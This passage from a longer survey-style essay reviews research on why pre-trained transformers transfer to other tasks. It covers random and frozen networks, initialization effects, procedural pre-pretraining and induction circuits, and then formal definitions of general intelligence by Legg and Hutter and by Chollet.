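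Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, looked for the limits of this flexibility. Each layer of a standard transformer applies fixed curves to its numbers. The researchers let a network learn the shape of those curves for one task, then froze the curves and trained new networks with them from random weights. With curves tuned to addition or nested arithmetic, networks learned two to three times as fast as standard transformers. The tuned designs rarely helped on other algorithmic tasks, and many did worse than the standard one. On text and computer code, tuning brought only small improvements, which carried over between datasets. So the standard transformer is a flexible learner, but it suits language much better than arithmetic.

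### What an untrained transformer can do

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the attention and feed-forward layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the token and position vectors and the output layer. The four tasks were adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence, adding two ten-digit numbers, and judging whether parentheses balance. Width in the table is the number of entries in each vector.

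| Task | Frozen random, width 1,024 | Frozen random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 53.0% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

A wide random network performs many random calculations at once. Zhong and Andreas found that training the token vectors steers the computation into a few directions in which the network already does something useful. This also explains the failures at width 16, where there are far fewer directions. Training only the output layer works much less well, and a network trained this way scored 0.4% on new sums in the remainder task.

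Calling the network "untrained" slightly overstates the result, because its input and output tables were trained. For the remainder task, these tables hold about 400,000 weights in total, since each table has 1,024 weights for each of 199 numbers. But the random network also solved the parentheses task, which has only four tokens and therefore much smaller tables.

Frozen random networks did much worse than fully trained ones when a task required storing a lot of detail. Zhong and Andreas tested small networks on memorizing random pairings of numbers. The fully trained network got 80.5% of them right, and the frozen random network got 4.5%. On simple children's stories, a frozen random network of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 14 and about 4 equally likely next tokens, respectively. The frozen network's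 loss was about the same as that of a fully trained network of width 32, and it produced mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense.

Later theory also supports this explanation. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a completely random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, a standard statistical method that predicts by averaging known examples and giving similar ones more weight. This result shows what a prompt can do in principle, but gradient training might not find such a solution.

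All this fits the finding that architecture accounts for most of the frozen GPT-2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 patches and ListOps. But architecture can't explain why a pre-trained body beats a randomly initialized one of the same design, so the second half of the argument is about starting weights.

### Weights set by hand

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, asked whether pre-training might help partly because it provides a good initialization. They examined a Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and noticed a pattern in its attention weights. They then wrote a similar pattern into untrained networks with a formula:

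$$W_QW_K^\top\approx 0.7Z+0.7I,\qquad W_VW_{\text{proj}}\approx 0.4Z-0.4I.$$

$W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ transforms the collected values before the layer adds them to its input. $Z$ is random noise and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first pattern makes a position attend to positions with similar vectors. Trockman and Kolter used wave-shaped position vectors, which are similar for nearby positions, so each image patch attends mainly to itself and its neighbors. The minus sign in the second pattern makes the layer subtract part of what it collects.

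They trained Vision Transformers of ten sizes and shapes on color CIFAR-10 images, and the formula raised accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. In one 12-layer network, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.4%. Copying the attention weights and position vectors from the pre-trained network gave 91.2%, so for these parts a formula with four constants did as well as training on ImageNet. But the copy left out the pre-trained feed-forward weights, so the formula may not replace pre-training as a whole. The benefit also depended on the training recipe. On ImageNet, it was 2.8 to 4.1 points with a simple recipe of 150 passes through the data, but only about half a point with a different recipe of 300 passes.

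The pattern was less clear in language models and often had the opposite signs. The sign matters for images, since flipping it in the second pattern lowered the CIFAR-10 score by nearly two points. These differences between language and image models count against Numendil's guess that well-trained transformers all end up in the same small region of weights. They also fit Lu and colleagues' finding that a body pre-trained on photographs did better on both CIFAR-10 tasks than one pre-trained on text.

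Trockman and Kolter saw smaller gains when they trained language models with their formula. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) later extended the approach to the feed-forward layers.

### Pre-training with little to learn

Another way to test the starting-weights view is to pre-train on something so simple that it can hardly teach general knowledge. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, did this with T5-Small. They fine-tuned it on six tasks: summarizing news, answering questions about a passage, turning questions or commands into formal queries (two datasets), translating Java into C#, and working out which chemicals react to form a given product. For each set of starting weights they calculated

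$$\text{share of benefit}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{score from random weights}}{\text{score of pre-trained T5}-\text{score from random weights}}$$

and averaged it over the six tasks.

| Starting weights | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| T5 with its full pre-training on text | 100% |
| T5 after 10,000 steps on Wikipedia | 77% |
| Trained to delete repeated tokens from random sequences | 65% |
| Trained to copy random sequences | 46% |
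| Random, with the mean and spread of the deletion-trained weights | 39% |
| Random, with one layer norm setting lowered | 21% |

The last row counts most against the general knowledge claim. Wu and colleagues lowered only the starting value of the layer norms that come before attention, and recovered about a fifth of the benefit of full pre-training on text. On summarization and formal queries, this change recovered more than 40%. That part of the benefit doesn't depend on text, because it comes only from correcting a poor default.

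Random starting weights, the default, performed very poorly. On questions about a passage, a network that started with them answered 17.2% correctly after training on 87,000 examples, while pre-trained T5 answered 77.5%. With a baseline this weak, almost any sensible change recovers a large share of the benefit. The chemistry task is closest to the transfer in dispute, because its inputs are molecules rather than sentences. Its scores were 39.2% from random weights, 40.5% after training to copy, 40.9% after training to delete repeats and 43.1% after full pre-training on text. The simple tasks therefore recovered a third to almost half of the small 3.9-point gain from text pre-training.

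In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel and colleagues trained image networks on photographs with random labels. When later trained on other images, these networks often learned faster than networks that started from scratch, even after allowing for the scale of the weights. Maennel and colleagues traced the benefit to the weights aligning with the main ways in which the images vary, though in some cases the later layers had become so specialized that they hid the benefit. Because the labels were random, knowledge of categories can't explain the faster learning, but the networks could still have learned what photographs are like. Since both stages used images, the result offers less support for the idea that training on text prepares a network for images.

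In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style networks on random integers, music, proteins, artificial grammars or cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule), and then on English, Dutch and Chinese text. Training on random integers slightly but consistently reduced the loss on text, even though they contain essentially nothing to predict. Music and grammars helped more, and English Wikipedia helped far more than any of them.

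The same experiment bears on the idea that pre-training brings a network's weights closer to the values they need. Across the different kinds of data, the networks with the lowest loss on text were also the ones whose attention weights changed least during the text stage, with a correlation of 0.96. But Veitsman and colleagues measured the change relative to the size of the weights at the start of that stage, so the same change would look smaller in a network whose weights had already grown. Random integers didn't reduce the later change, so their small benefit must come from something else. A lower loss also didn't reliably improve scores on tests of grammar and comprehension.

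### Better starting weights for the baseline

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning about poor baselines. Several groups had reported that language models learn text better after a short first stage of training on procedural data, which is meaningless data generated by a simple program. Stern and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a network of 400 million weights. They trained it first on 164 million tokens from neural cellular automata, which are grids of colored cells that a random network updates step by step, and then on about 9 billion tokens of web text. The first stage lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4% compared with a network trained on the text alone.

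Stern and colleagues next changed only the scale of the embedding table's starting values, from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.02. The network trained on text alone improved by 9.0%, more than the first stage had gained, and the two methods' results became indistinguishable. The researchers didn't search again for the best amount of procedural data under the new setting, so this comparison alone could understate the benefit of the first stage.

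In a second set of experiments, they did search for each method's best starting weights and compared the methods at those settings. A first stage on cellular automata or bracket sequences still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage disappeared with 1 billion. The best starting weights at that size again used a standard deviation of 1 for the embeddings, along with other changes, so no single scale is right for every network.

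Stern and colleagues also fixed the total computation, so any first stage left less for training on text. Under this limit, the first stage never lowered the final loss. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating them was a better use of the computation than adding a first stage.

These experiments test transfer from meaningless data to text, the opposite direction from the frozen GPT-2, so they can't show that its gains have the same cause. But they show that a gain of several percent over one default initialization is weak evidence that anything useful carried over. Most of the frozen GPT-2's gains over random weights were only 2 to 6 points. T5's 26-point lead over the best transformer trained from scratch on ListOps is harder to explain this way, although Wu and colleagues' random baseline lost even more than that on reading comprehension.

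The starting-weights view also doesn't fully explain the results with little text, because the benefit remained when the baseline was well initialized. The tasks in the transfer literature have little data too, especially the protein task.

### More than the scale of the weights

The main evidence against this view is a control in which Lu and colleagues copied only the mean and spread of GPT-2's weights. This control did much worse than GPT-2 on CIFAR-10 patches. They also kept GPT-2's attention weights frozen, which counts further against the view because a good starting point mostly helps weights that are later trained.

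Copying the statistics of pre-trained weights preserves their size but not their arrangement. Shuffling the entries of a query matrix would leave their mean and spread unchanged, but the matrix's product with the key matrix would lose the diagonal that Trockman and Kolter found useful. Four constants describe Trockman and Kolter's whole pattern, so a network can inherit something more specific than scale that is still far less than knowledge.

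Wu and colleagues found that copying only the statistics of the deletion-trained network's weights recovered 39% of the benefit, while using the actual weights recovered 65%. Roughly 26 percentage points therefore depended on how the weights were arranged. The remaining 35 points required natural text, but the tasks mostly involved language.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the arrangement of weights matters. In *What Survives the Reset*, they built a small circuit by hand into a random network without changing the scale of its weights, and recovered the full benefit of an earlier round of training on English.

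## The case that simple reusable computations are what transfers

A third explanation falls between the general knowledge claim and the starting-weights view. It holds that when a network trained on text is applied to other tasks, it reuses only a small set of learned operations, such as copying an earlier token, finding a match or keeping track of open brackets. These operations contain no facts about the world, but they depend on how the weights are arranged as well as on their scale, so shuffling the weights would destroy them.

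If this view is right, the gain should come from particular parts of the network, so moving those parts to another network should move the gain too. Pre-training on meaningless data should produce the same gain if predicting the data takes the same operation, but pre-training on scrambled versions of the data shouldn't. And because a network can also learn a simple operation from its new task, the gain should shrink as training on that task continues.

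### The induction circuit, step by step

An induction circuit continues a repeated pattern. Given the sequence "a b c a b", it predicts c, because c followed b the first time. The circuit needs two kinds of attention head, in different layers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| Previous token | – | a | b | c | a |

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the current vector. The vector at position 3 now encodes both c and the fact that b came before it.
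2. In a later layer, an induction head computes a query at position 5 that encodes the current token, b. Its keys encode the previous token at each position, which is the bottom row of the table. The only b in that row is at position 3, so position 3 gets most of the attention.
3. The value at position 3 encodes the token there, c. The head copies it to position 5, and the output layer turns it into a prediction.

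The induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head because its keys use the previous-token head's output. The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so a, b and c could also be musical notes.

The previous-token head must attend by position alone, although attention normally depends on content. Fittschen and colleagues worked out how their networks manage this. The first layer adds a constant vector at every position, and the head builds its queries and keys almost entirely from that constant. The networks also rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the position, a method called rotary embedding. With constant queries and keys, the match between two positions depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between them:

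$$\ell(\Delta)=\sum_{p=1}^{32}A_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta-\varphi_p)$$

Here $\theta_p$ is how far pair $p$ rotates per position, and training sets the strength $A_p$ and the offset $\varphi_p$. If $\varphi_p=\theta_p$, the term is largest at $\Delta=1$, the previous token. The fast-rotating pairs work this way. The slow ones barely change over short distances, and they lower the score of every nearby position by about the same amount, leaving only the previous token above zero.

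### Moving the circuit into another network

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether this circuit accounts for the benefit of earlier training. They trained 12-layer networks with 127 million weights in two stages. The first stage used English, German or Turkish text, English with each word replaced by its part of speech, or Shuffle-Dyck. This last one is an artificial language of brackets in which every bracket closes but different types may cross, as in `( [ ) ]`. They call a network from this stage a donor.

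Between the stages they threw away the embedding table, the output layer and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The second stage always used new English text and a new tokenizer, so only the body of the network carried over from a donor. The table lists how much the best donor of each kind lowered perplexity, compared with a network that skipped the first stage.

| English words in second stage | English | German | Turkish | Parts of speech | Shuffle-Dyck |
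|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 45% | 35% | 37% | 20% | 11% |
| 30 million | 21% | 14% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 million | 3% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 300 million | 1% | – | – | – | 3% |

After 10 million words of the second stage, the German and Turkish donors provided about four-fifths of the English donor's gain, so most of that gain didn't come from knowledge of English. The gain had nearly disappeared by 100 million words. Pre-training on only a million words of English, German or Turkish was worse than none. It raised perplexity by 24 to 51% after 10 or 30 million words of the second stage, and nobody knows why.

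To find induction heads, Fittschen and colleagues gave the networks sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence. In a longer run, the English donor's advantage peaked at about 30% while only the donor had induction heads. It then shrank as the baseline formed its own between about 15 and 30 million words. The donor's heads stayed in nearly the same places when the second stage used different random seeds, while the baseline's appeared in different places each time.

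The researchers next tested whether the correlation was causal. They copied parts of the English donor into a random network. In a separate test, they replaced the same parts of the donor with random weights. After training each network on 30 million words of English, they calculated how much of the donor's gain it achieved.

| Parts | Copied into a random network | Replaced in the donor |
|---|---|---|
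| First layer, two previous-token heads, four induction heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| First layer alone | 14% | 30% |
| The six circuit heads alone | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads alone | −12% | 97% |

The copied circuit contains less than 8% of the network's weights but provides 79% of the gain. Replacing the circuit removes nearly all of the gain, but this result is less specific to the circuit because replacing the first layer alone removes 70%, and every later layer depends on the first. The copying test isolates the circuit better, since the six circuit heads add 65 points to what the first layer provides, compared with 23 for six random heads.

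Copied weights could still carry traces of English. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues wrote the circuit by hand into a random network. They used the donor to decide where to put the heads and how strong to make them, but copied none of its weights. After 30 million words, the hand-built network reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the baseline, so it achieved 102% of the donor's gain. At this stage of training, a single content-free operation is enough to account for the whole benefit of training on 100 million words of English.

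### What the circuit can explain about images and proteins

This result is for transfer into English text, measured only by perplexity, in one small network design. It shows that a large gain from pre-training on language can come from an operation that involves no knowledge. It can't show that the frozen GPT-2's gains on photographs and proteins had the same source, and there are reasons to doubt that they did.

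The circuit matches exact tokens. In text, with thousands of different tokens, a repeated token narrows down what comes next. A protein has only about 20 common amino acids, so each one recurs about every 20 positions, and a match on a single token is nearly useless. Lu and colleagues fed in pixels as brightness values, which makes exact matches hard to tell from close ones. They also trained new position vectors for GPT-2, so any previous-token head that relied on the old vectors would have worked only if the new ones restored the information it used.

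Veitsman and colleagues offer some evidence from the opposite direction. They found that training a network on protein sequences before text lowered its loss on text only slightly, much as training on random integers did. Apparently a transformer learns little from proteins that it can reuse for text, at least when each amino acid is one token.

Bit memory resembles induction more than Lu and colleagues' other tasks do, because the network has to find the stored string that matches the visible bits and copy the missing ones. But a random network with GPT-2's weight statistics also solved this task, so success doesn't require a circuit learned in pre-training. A direct test would be to put the hand-built circuit into a random network and train that network on pixels or proteins.

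### Music, code and brackets

The idea that meaningless structure can prepare a network for language is older than the frozen GPT-2 experiment. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained three-layer LSTMs (1,150 units per layer) on data other than ordinary text, then froze those layers and trained only new word vectors on Spanish. This is nearly the reverse of Lu and colleagues' design, which went from language to other tasks.

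| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words, as common as in Spanish | 493 |
| Classical piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs of symbols | 171 |
| Java code without comments | 139 |

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that pairs that crossed freely worked as well as nested ones, though they had expected nesting to matter because many linguists consider it central to grammar. To make the crossing version, they took random words with Spanish frequencies and placed each word twice, some distance apart. Repeating the words this way cut perplexity by about two-thirds, which suggests that the useful skill was remembering a token and expecting it again. The models were LSTMs, which have no attention heads, so this skill doesn't have to take the form of an induction circuit.

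Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) later did similar experiments with transformers in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, comparing four artificial languages. Three use brackets, and the simplest of these requires only counting. Let $d(i)$ be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones up to position $i$. A string is balanced if $d(i)$ never falls below zero and ends at zero. Attention can easily track this count. If opening brackets have value +1 and closing brackets −1, a head that weights all positions up to $i$ equally outputs $d(i)/i$. When different types of bracket may cross, the network needs one such count per type. Strict nesting of several types is harder, because the network must also work out which of the unclosed brackets opened last.

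Hu and colleagues predicted that the best language would have hierarchical structure and also be easy for transformers to learn in a way that extends to longer strings. Shuffle-Dyck, which meets both conditions, did best. In their largest test, they trained a network with a billion weights first on Shuffle-Dyck and then on web text. It matched the baseline's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer than the baseline's 1.63 billion.

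Hu and colleagues' controls suggest that the network benefited from an operation it learned on brackets, rather than from earlier training in general. Training first on random strings made it worse at text than skipping the first stage. Imitation data that matched the brackets' frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples, but didn't follow the bracket rule, helped less than real bracket data. They also identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After the network had trained on English, it predicted text better with only those heads switched on than with a random half.

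One of Hu and colleagues' results doesn't fit the reusable-operations view well. Copying is supposed to be one of the operations that transfer, but training on their fourth language, which repeats a string exactly, as in `1 2 3 1 2 3`, didn't help with text at all. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) later trained small transformers to copy random sequences and then to look up stored values. Transferring only the attention layers gave an accuracy 80 points higher than transferring the whole network. Copying had evidently produced useful attention layers, but also feed-forward weights that interfered with the second task. Hu and colleagues transferred the whole network, so similar interference may explain why copying didn't help in their experiment.

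### Sorting, stacks and cellular automata

Jiang and colleagues tried about ten kinds of procedural data, including sorting, removing duplicates and balancing brackets. Their lookup test lists 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then repeats one marker. The answer is the value that followed that marker earlier, which is what an induction circuit finds. Two-layer transformers scored 10% when trained on this task alone and 98% when trained on nested brackets first.

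The benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within the first-stage sequences. It also fell sharply when they kept those sequences intact but shuffled the resulting weights within each layer, so the scale of the weights can't explain it. Wu and colleagues had found a weaker effect of this kind. On four of their six tasks, random weights with the right means and spreads did almost as well as the actual weights from simple pre-training. Both results can be right, because summarizing news may depend more on a good starting scale than on an exact lookup.

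Jiang and colleagues also trained networks of up to 1.3 billion weights on ordinary data. After a short first stage on procedural data, the networks needed 55% of the web text, 67% of the computer code or 86% of the mathematics problems to reach the baseline's loss. Different operations helped with different tasks. Brackets were best for lookup, for instance, while a simple cellular automaton helped with addition.

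In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used more varied data, generating each sequence by applying a new random rule to a 12-by-12 grid. A network could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. They first trained networks of 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of these sequences. The larger networks then reached 4 to 6% lower perplexity on text, code and mathematics than networks trained from scratch, and learned up to 1.6 times as fast.

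These automata helped more than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of text, but the comparison may be unfair to text. Earlier studies, including the automata study, restarted the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Stern and colleagues found that restarting it hurts a network that trains on text in both stages. Their better starting weights also erased the automata's advantage in one of the experiments they repeated.

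Lee and colleagues found that replacing the attention weights after the first stage hurt performance most, and that networks trained on automata had 22 times as many induction-like heads as randomly initialized ones. That ratio is less impressive than it sounds because an untrained network has almost no such heads, but it does show that a network can begin to form them without seeing any text. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) also attributes transfer from music to language to attention weights. It points to parallels between the two, such as a theme that returns later in a piece, but these can't identify which operation transfers.

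Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) provide the most specific evidence about which operation matters, in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. They trained networks of 135 and 360 million weights to simulate a stack, a memory that removes the most recently added item first. For example, after "add A, add B, remove, add C", a stack holds A and C. They then trained the networks on educational web text and on questions that take several steps to answer.

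Stack training raised the smaller network's score on the MuSiQue question set by 3.9 points out of 100, although the network predicted text no better than before. The gains came from questions in which each step needs the previous answer, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Scores on questions that compare separate facts, such as which of two films is older, didn't consistently improve.

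Shinnick and colleagues then kept the same inputs but changed the stack to a queue, where the oldest item leaves first. Networks trained this way did worse on the questions than networks with no first stage. A general improvement in starting weights doesn't easily explain this, since the two versions led to similar loss on text. The operations involved don't easily explain it either, because a queue requires just as much memory as a stack. Stack training helped most when it came before the text, less in the middle and not at all afterward.

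Veitsman and colleagues got a less encouraging result with the smallest GPT-2 design. Networks trained first on music or artificial grammars needed only about 60% of the usual token budget to match the baseline's loss. But only training first on English Wikipedia clearly improved scores on language tests, by a little over one point. Either the operations that reduce loss aren't the ones these tests need, or the networks were too small for a difference to show.

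### How reliable the gains are

Hu and colleagues' 33% saving comes from a single run of the larger network. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested the method on English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish. They used networks of 253 to 884 million weights, two tokenizers and four bracket languages, and ran every combination with three random seeds.

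The result was only partly replicated. For English, the smallest networks improved in all three runs in seven of eight combinations. For the other five languages together, they improved consistently in 13 of 40 combinations, got worse consistently in 6, and improved with some seeds but got worse with others in the remaining 21. Only one combination, nested brackets of 128 types with the tokenizer from Meta's Llama 3 model, helped in every run in all six languages.

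The tokenizer may explain part of this. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and the other tokenizer, from Google's Gemma 3, splits numbers into digits. A network has to match groups of digits instead of single tokens, which makes the intended operation harder to learn. This would fit the reusable-operations view, but it also means a small technical choice can determine whether anything useful transfers.

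The largest study, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026), found more stable gains and a different reason for them. The researchers trained networks of 500 million to 7 billion weights, mostly on 21 billion tokens and in one case on 100 billion. They trained three of the network sizes on each of four mixtures of text, code and mathematics. Training first on Shuffle-Dyck raised the average score on ten tests by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations. Training first on ordinary text made little difference, so the extra training steps weren't responsible for the gains.

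Yamaguchi and colleagues found that only the kinds of procedural data that improved long-range retrieval, such as repeating a list from much earlier in a text, also raised test scores. They found no consistent link between better test scores and better judgments of grammar, although Hu and colleagues had suggested that brackets teach a network something about grammar. Retrieval is much simpler than grammar and could be useful in many kinds of data. However, most of these comparisons come from single runs, and the three-billion-weight network gained nothing on one of the four mixtures.

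These lasting gains seem to conflict with the fading that Fittschen and colleagues saw within 100 million words, but the two results may involve different operations. Ordinary text is full of short repeats, so a network soon learns induction on its own, and an inherited circuit only saves time. Text may give a network much less practice at retrieving something from thousands of tokens back, so earlier training in that skill could keep helping. Fittschen and colleagues' own bracket donor fits this explanation. It formed no induction heads, but in one long run it kept a small, steady advantage after most of the English donor's lead had gone, though nobody has identified the operation responsible.

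Stern and colleagues found that networks got worse at predicting brackets, automata and code as soon as training on text began. Some of what the networks learned from these tasks may still have survived, because a network can lose what applies only to bracket strings and keep attention heads that it then uses for text. Fittschen and colleagues' networks kept such heads.

### Whether a stock of operations could amount to intelligence

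A defender of the general knowledge claim could accept all of this and still object that explaining an ability by simple computations doesn't rule out its being intelligence, since everything a computer does comes down to simple steps. If training on text gives a network a large enough stock of operations that work on any sequence, that stock might be part of general intelligence.

Induction heads lend some support to this objection. As Fittschen and colleagues mention, the heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as language models get better at learning from examples in their prompts. Learning a new task from a few examples is much closer to most people's idea of intelligence than sorting photographs. Lee and colleagues go further and ask whether natural language is the only path to intelligence. They suspect that text is useful for its structure rather than its meaning.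 They hope eventually to pre-train entirely on synthetic data and use a small, carefully chosen body of text only for fine-tuning.

If we accept the objection that matching and counting are steps toward general intelligence, then a network trained only on brackets has taken some of those steps, and a gain on an unrelated task is no longer a sign that text taught it something special. Lee and colleagues would probably welcome that conclusion, but Ballout and colleagues could not, because they credited language with teaching general knowledge.

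The objection also depends on how well the operations combine. A person who can remember, compare and count can combine those skills to play an unfamiliar card game from its rules. The operations in these experiments look much narrower, since practice with a stack helped with chains of facts but not with comparisons. Every network also trained on millions of new tokens before anyone measured the benefit. That training could have taught it how to use each operation for the task, so the gains are weak evidence that a network can combine its operations to solve a problem it hasn't practiced.

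## What general intelligence would require

On ListOps, Lu and colleagues' frozen GPT-2 scored 38.4%, about four points more than the same network with random weights. Whether that difference is relevant to general intelligence depends on the definition. Researchers have proposed several, some based on what a system can do and others on how little it needs in order to learn.

### Success in every computable environment

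Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and reduced them to one idea: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a quiz. They then wrote the idea as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

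- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

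There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter based their weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10, although one polynomial fits those numbers and continues with 58. Favoring simple environments also avoids the no-free-lunch result, in which every learner performs equally well on average because all environments are weighted equally.

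An agent with only a narrow skill scores low under this formula. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, because the learner can earn some reward in almost every environment.

A network fine-tuned on ListOps is in the same position as Deep Blue, so four more points there barely change its score. It's fairer to the general knowledge claim to treat the pre-trained network and the fine-tuning procedure together as the agent, since that combination can learn many tasks. The benefit of text is then a difference between two agents, one starting from weights trained on text and the other from random weights:

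$$\Upsilon(\pi_{\text{text}})-\Upsilon(\pi_{\text{random}})=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\left(V_\mu^{\pi_{\text{text}}}-V_\mu^{\pi_{\text{random}}}\right)$$

Each transfer experiment estimates the bracketed term for one environment. Researchers have tested a few dozen environments at most, which they chose because they were interesting or convenient. Transfer can be negative, so some of the untested terms may be below zero. Positive results on ListOps, pixel images and proteins therefore leave nearly all of the sum unknown.

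Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language can add a fixed number of bits to a program. Legg and Hutter expected this number to be small for any reasonable language, but even 100 extra bits would change a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, there is no obvious reason to use these weights.

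### Skill discounted by experience and priors

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thought that measuring skill was a mistake in the first place. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can give a system high skill at any number of tasks with almost no ability to generalize. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. In simplified form, the measure looks like this:

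$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system has when it starts a task, and experience is what it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty increases as test situations differ more from what the system has practiced. Chollet also argued that intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and that we should compare general AI with people and give it priors similar to theirs.

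The frozen GPT-2 and its random counterpart trained on the same ListOps examples, so they had equal experience on the task. The pre-trained network scored about 12% higher (38.4 versus 34.3), but it also started with whatever it had learned from text. If that prior knowledge added more than 12% to the denominator, the pre-trained network was less intelligent by this measure. Nobody has measured how much it added. Learning in fewer gradient steps wouldn't change the comparison, because both networks would still receive the same examples.

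*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. The doubt seems right to me as a matter of ordinary usage, since we would still call a retired mathematician intelligent who had become slow to learn new subjects.

### The same ListOps score under two definitions

Suppose two systems each get 65% of new ListOps expressions right. One is a network fine-tuned on 96,000 labeled expressions. The other is a language model that has never seen a ListOps expression and works only from a paragraph explaining the rules.

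Under Chollet's definition, the rule reader has the advantage. A label that is one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, so 96,000 labels carry up to about 319,000 bits. A 60-word statement of the rules takes about 3,000 bits as plain text. The rule reader therefore reached the same skill with roughly a hundredth of the information, even without counting the 96,000 expressions themselves. It also had to generalize further, since it had no similar expressions to practice on.

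But the rule reader relied on English, and its training text probably explained brackets, maximums and medians many times. Under Chollet's measure, this prior learning also lowers its score. The comparison is fair only if both systems start from the same pre-trained model, and in that case the rule reader scores much higher.

To apply Legg and Hutter's definition, suppose an environment provides the rules and 100,000 questions, with a reward of 1/100,000 for each right answer. The rule reader earns a total reward of 0.65. The fine-tuned network also earns 0.65 if it is trained beforehand, because the formula doesn't account for how an agent got its skill. If the network has to learn during the test, and answers 10% of the first 96,000 questions and 65% of the rest correctly, it earns only about 0.12.

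A system that can follow a paragraph of rules for ListOps differs from the fine-tuned network more in other environments than on ListOps itself. It can probably follow a paragraph of rules for an unfamiliar card game and earn rewards there too, while the fine-tuned network can only choose a digit.

Like the first system, all the networks in the experiments on ListOps, images and proteins learned from labeled examples. None had to solve a task from its rules, which would have been much better evidence of general intelligence on either definition.

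### Capability and generality as separate quantities

*General Intelligence Disentangled via a Generality Metric for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe et al., 2021) proposes measuring a system's capability separately from its generality. Capability is the area under the curve of the system's success rate plotted against task difficulty. Generality is high when the system solves nearly all tasks up to some difficulty and few harder ones.

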